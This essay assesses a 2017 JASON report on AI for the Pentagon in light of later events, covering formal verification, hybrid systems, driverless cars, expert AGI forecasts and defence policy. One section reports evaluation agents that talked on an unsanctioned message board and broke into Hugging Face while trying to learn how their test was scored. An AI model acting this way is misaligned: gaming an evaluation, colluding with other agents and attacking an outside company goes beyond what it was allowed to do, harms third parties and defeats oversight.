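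Software is closer to JASON's concerns. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved, using a different checker, Rocq, that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs come to about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way.

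The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, yet a proof can establish something about a program's response to every one of them. JASON thought this was impossible for a neural network, but the programs proved here are conventional ones. Claude's weights remain unverified, and the proofs don't guarantee what it will write next. In both cases the checker verified only the network's output.

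The proofs also have limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 entry points to the libraries and assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to stating the right property and modelling the right machine. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a verified compression program and found a fault in the Lean software that ran it.

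JASON's remedy is therefore a good one wherever people can state exactly what they want. For many military tasks, they can't. No checker can certify that the object in a photograph is a tank, because there is no formal definition to check the answer against. A supervising component can still limit what the system does, for instance by blocking weapon release outside a set area, but this gives much weaker assurance than a proof.

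### Who gets the credit

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of pure deep learning, has long argued that AI must combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to explicit statements. He sees language models that use conventional programs for part of their work as vindicating that view. Lean is a good example for his case because it is highly symbolic.

The usual reply is that hybrid systems owe most of their success to the general-purpose model. Lean had existed for years without anyone using it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and what changed was the model. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, turned the known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI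 also wrote out its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, in Lean. The symbolic part of these systems is a standard tool that any capable model can use, unlike AlphaGo's search, which its designers built for a single game.

The reply seems right about where the proofs came from, since Lean's error messages help a model correct itself but don't supply the ideas. Marcus has the stronger argument about why anyone believes the result, because 17 million unchecked lines would have convinced no one. JASON proposed supervision as a way to establish trust, so the Lean results support its point. Its broader forecast, that networks would become building blocks in hybrid architectures, also came true, though JASON probably did not picture one very large block with a few small ones around it.

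### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars were a public test of the "ilities". JASON gave two conflicting accounts of these cars. One blamed policy for the delay, and the other expected another decade of hard work on military ground vehicles. JASON based the second view on the great many only slightly unusual situations a car has to handle, such as telling old lane markings from new ones after roadworks, driving in snow, and dealing with potholes, careless children and windblown rubbish bins.

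The second view has aged better. In 2020, driverless cars were still in trials in narrowly defined areas, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). Late that year Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless taxis to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. Arizona had welcomed such cars for years, so if policy had been the main obstacle, a service there should have come sooner and spread faster. By 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several large American cities, but only in areas it had prepared for.

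Regulators did sometimes slow deployment. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, but only after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, so the suspension doesn't show policy lagging behind a finished technology. Self-driving taxis on mapped city streets don't settle the question for military use, where JASON expected tougher performance requirements, perhaps with somewhat laxer safety standards. Its ten-year estimate was also a minimum.

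### The Pentagon's change of tone

In 2020 a Pentagon call for research proposals cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" as evidence that machine learning worked, but it also warned that tiny changes in operating conditions could easily defeat deep learning. Widder and colleagues found the call among 7,187 documents from Pentagon funding calls between 2007 and 2023, which they searched by computer and then read selectively.

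The tone was very different in calls from 2017 and 2018, which described deep learning's "crippling fragility". One implied that deep learning needed too much data to be workable for controlling military systems, and several barred applicants from using it. Widder and colleagues date the change to about 2020, after which officials described AI as inevitable while still listing its faults. A 2021 call predicted, without citing a source, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but conceded that deep learning offered few guarantees about behaviour. The researchers use the term "one small problem" caveat for cases where officials praise a method, name an outstanding flaw and ask for money to fix it.

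The calls also show continuing interest in hybrid systems. In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted a camera that would combine learned vision with symbolic reasoning about what people in a scene were doing. In a 2022 call, DARPA again asked for symbolic representations, but this time the machine was to learn them by working with a human analyst.

Widder and colleagues are critics of military funding, and they present their reading as indicative rather than as a count. Their statement that the department considered deep learning "wholly unsuitable" until about 2020 looks too sweeping, given that JASON had urged it to invest in the field in January 2017. Even so, the quotations show that officials kept describing much the same weaknesses as JASON had but stopped treating them as a reason to wait.

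## How remote AGI was, and how expert forecasts moved

JASON thought AGI was remote because of how AI had progressed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with modest chess knowledge and a huge amount of fast searching. That summer the New York Times predicted that this approach would fail at Go, and that a computer victory over a human Go champion would show that AI was becoming as good as "the real thing". AlphaGo won in 2016 with neural networks, reinforcement learning and a search that ran on many processors at once. Both machines had mastered games that people associated with human insight, but neither could do anything else, and JASON saw no breakthrough in general cognition in either.

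This is good evidence that Go was a poor test of general intelligence, but weaker evidence about how far away general intelligence was, because the methods were becoming less specialised. Deep Blue's engineers had built chess knowledge into it, whereas AlphaGo learned much of its play from examples and from games against itself. By the end of 2017, its successor AlphaZero had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm.

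JASON also had a narrow idea of where AGI might come from. It treated AGI as a small part of knowledge representation and reasoning, one of about seven sub-fields of AI. Its statement that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI fairly described that small research area. But the state of that area would reveal very little about progress toward AGI if general abilities came out of deep learning instead, which is roughly what happened when language models arrived.

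### The AI100 statement in context

For support, JASON quoted *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The report's 17-member panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

Unlike JASON, the AI100 panel asked how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. It covered eight areas, such as transport and healthcare, and left out military uses. Its leaders, Grosz and Stone, explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018) that the report concentrated on specialised technologies because general intelligence was "much further from realization". JASON's defence study was therefore citing a passing remark about AGI from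 a report on city life. The two groups also weren't fully independent, since William Press, one of the 17 panellists, was a member of JASON.

The AI100 panel justified its view of the technology by writing that each application typically took years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". JASON made the same point when it told the Pentagon that progress was "domain specific". This was a reasonable description of AI in 2016, but by 2020 a single language model could attempt translation, trivia and arithmetic. JASON was probably not the only advisory group to rely on the panel. According to AI100's *2021 Study Panel Report* (2021), the first report influenced discussions on government advisory boards in several countries.

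Stuart Russell, who had briefed JASON that July, agreed that AI posed no imminent threat but rejected the statement's implication that it posed no long-term risk. His comments appear in gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a 2016 news article on a marketing company's site. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) objected that the panel offered no argument or evidence for another claim in the report, that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". He attributed the claim to tribalism, an urge to defend the field against perceived attacks.

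The charge of tribalism is a guess about motives, and JASON never said that superhuman machines were impossible, but Russell's argument about timing does apply to JASON. He wrote that when to start worrying depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. JASON inferred from AGI's distance that concern about it was uninformed, without asking how long it would take to make such machines safe.

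### What researchers thought about existential risk

JASON cited no survey when it wrote that the claimed existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. Researchers were already arguing in public about what their colleagues believed. Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, had arranged a one-question poll of 193 fellows of the main American AI society. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% expected superintelligence to arrive, but in more than 25 years. Etzioni took this to mean that few experts saw AI as a threat.

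Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the poll had no question about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. This exchange appeared about two months before JASON published its report.

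A larger survey was under way while JASON was hearing its briefings. Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results, too late for JASON to use. Half the respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Some respondents also read an argument by Russell about why highly capable AI might be dangerous, and 70% of them thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Almost half wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.

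The same survey gives JASON some support. 63% of respondents said that working on Russell's problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Respondents also thought good outcomes much more likely than terrible ones. Many of them seem to have thought that the risk was real but not urgent, which is very different from thinking that the people who raised it were uninformed.

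Only about a fifth of those contacted replied, and people with strong opinions about the future of AI may have been more willing to reply. JASON could still have been right about "most" if nearly everyone who didn't reply was dismissive. But JASON offered no evidence of that, and the existing evidence suggests otherwise.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, usefully distinguish denying that AI poses serious dangers from doubting how large they are. JASON's remark reads like denial, but its advice on AGI spending requires only doubt about timing. The survey is hardly neutral, since its aim is to classify sceptical arguments by the mistake each one involves, but it makes a fair point about timing, which is that methods for making AI safe may take longer to develop than AI itself.

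### How the forecasts moved

The surveys also asked for dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition concerns what is feasible, not what companies have adopted. An earlier survey, described in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), used a lower standard, asking about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

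Each respondent gave three points on a curve, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the average curve reaches 50%. The 2023 figures and the comparison with 2022 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later paper by Grace and colleagues.

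| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout, so researchers expected the technology sooner without becoming much more pessimistic about its effects.

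The last column is strange because respondents expected full automation of labour about 70 to 100 years after machines could do every task. The surveys defined full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The difference seems to come mostly from how the researchers asked the question. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon or AI researcher, which may have made them think of more obstacles. Smaller changes in wording also mattered. In 2016, people who gave the year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence typically chose one 40 years away. Others, asked how likely it was within 40 years, typically said 30%, although an answer consistent with the first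 group's would have been 50%.

The surveys are therefore better evidence of how widely expert opinions differed, and which way they moved, than of a precise date such as 2061 or 2047. Respondents also underestimated some of the progress in language. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but chatbots were doing this three years early.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a newer panel that included computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people from AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the panel's views with those of AI company leaders, who expected superintelligence much sooner. The institute's experts still gave an average 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks. In 2017 JASON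 came closer to dismissing that possibility than to giving it such odds.

### What was knowable in January 2017

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already forecast human-level AGI in his blog post *Goodbye 2011, Hello 2012*, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. He had held this view for some time, largely because of the growth in computing power. The forecast looked extreme in 2011 but no longer does, although 2025 passed without general agreement that AGI had arrived.

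Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a more cautious forecast in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published a month before JASON's first briefing. He saw at least a 10% chance that someone would develop, within 20 years, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. His examples of such AI included systems that could do, unaided, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016.

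A 10% forecast is hard to prove wrong, and Karnofsky's runs until 2036. But it was not a fringe view, since the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year gave high-level machine intelligence, a stricter standard, a 10% chance by 2025. Military planners often work on systems that will stay in service for 30 years or more, so a one-in-ten chance within a decade or two should have interested them. JASON could not have known how well transformers would work, but it could have told its sponsor that AGI was unlikely soon, that experts disagreed widely, and that AGI had a substantial chance, though less than even, of arriving while the weapons the sponsor was planning were still in service.

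### How broad AI is in late 2026

JASON's broader definition of AGI is a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures part of this ability by putting a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

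Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. JASON discounted AlphaGo's success at Go, another supposed test of general intelligence, mainly because AlphaGo could do nothing else. That objection doesn't apply to the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, which also write software, translate and answer questions about photographs.

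Recent models are much less impressive as employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

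Current models fall short of AGI if it means the ability to do "any intellectual task", because one ordinary task that people can do and models can't is enough to fail that definition. This holds even though the evidence is only a few tasks at one research organisation, Epoch AI, whose staff may be unusually demanding. But current models are also too general for "domain specific" to describe AI well.

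### Whether machines now have goals of their own

JASON's other definition requires long-term goals and intent, which JASON contrasted with the rule-following of existing weapons. An incident in July 2026 fits neither description. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

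OpenAI gave the agents the goal of doing well in the evaluation, and they chose for themselves to investigate the scoring, work together and attack an outside company. These were subgoals, steps that looked useful for the task they already had. Russell described this mechanism in 2019. He argued that a machine will seek things like resources or its own survival as subgoals of whatever objective its designers give it, so it can do things nobody wanted without having a will of its own.

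The incident doesn't meet JASON's definition, because METR's findings don't show the agents pursuing a lasting aim unrelated to the evaluation. AI100's phrase was "self-sustaining long-term goals", and the goal of scoring well on a test seems unlikely to outlast the test. But JASON treated the absence of independent goals as a reason to see existing systems as no step towards AGI, and by extension as a reason for calm. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company in pursuit of a test score, which is good reason to doubt that the absence of independent goals justifies calm.

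### The case that today's methods will fall short

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its *Future of AI Research* (2025), and 76% thought that scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to do so. The survey dates from early 2025, before much of the progress described here, but that progress has not refuted the best argument for the majority's view.

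Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a test suite can tell whether a program runs. Much professional work has no such check. A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and which of 20 results matters, and may not find out for years whether the decision was good. If training improves models mainly where answers are easy to check, they could become superhuman in mathematics and remain mediocre at this kind of judgment.

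Epoch AI's results fit that prediction. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This may be the most serious problem, because a model that could recognise better work could use its own assessments for training, but with this bias it would reinforce its mistakes.

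The obvious weakness of this argument is that people can supply the missing judgments, as raters already do when they train chatbots. This is slow and expensive, but companies have a lot of money to spend on it. Models also went from under 1% to more than 70% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, so a list of their weaknesses can quickly become outdated. The lack of cheap checks looks like a serious bottleneck for current methods, but nobody has shown that it is permanent, and JASON's experience is a reason not to read too much into what the latest systems can't do.

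### "Modest" spending and later policy

JASON's call for a "modest" AGI portfolio was probably good advice on where to spend research money in 2017. Several of JASON's briefers worked on cognitive architectures, hand-designed models of how memory, reasoning and learning fit together. A large AGI programme might well have funded their work. Language models came from deep learning, which JASON told the Pentagon to fund. Private companies then paid for most of the development, and the Pentagon bought the results. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

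The advice was a worse guide to how much attention AGI deserved. A department can spend little on building a technology and still have staff who track it, estimate when rivals might have it and plan for its failures. JASON recommended that the Pentagon have experts to follow the fastest-moving areas of AI, but said AGI was not one of those areas.

Congress has since moved in the other direction and begun to plan for AGI, though the spending is still modest. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Lawmakers took a much smaller step in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee must examine technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what rivals are doing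 and work out how the military could adopt such systems while people keep the ability to override them. Its report to Congress is due in January 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is weaker evidence of a change of mind than its title suggests. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). An agency could therefore use the term even for a spam filter. In 2017 JASON had warned the Pentagon that the public might take another term, "autonomous weapons", to mean machines with a will of their own.
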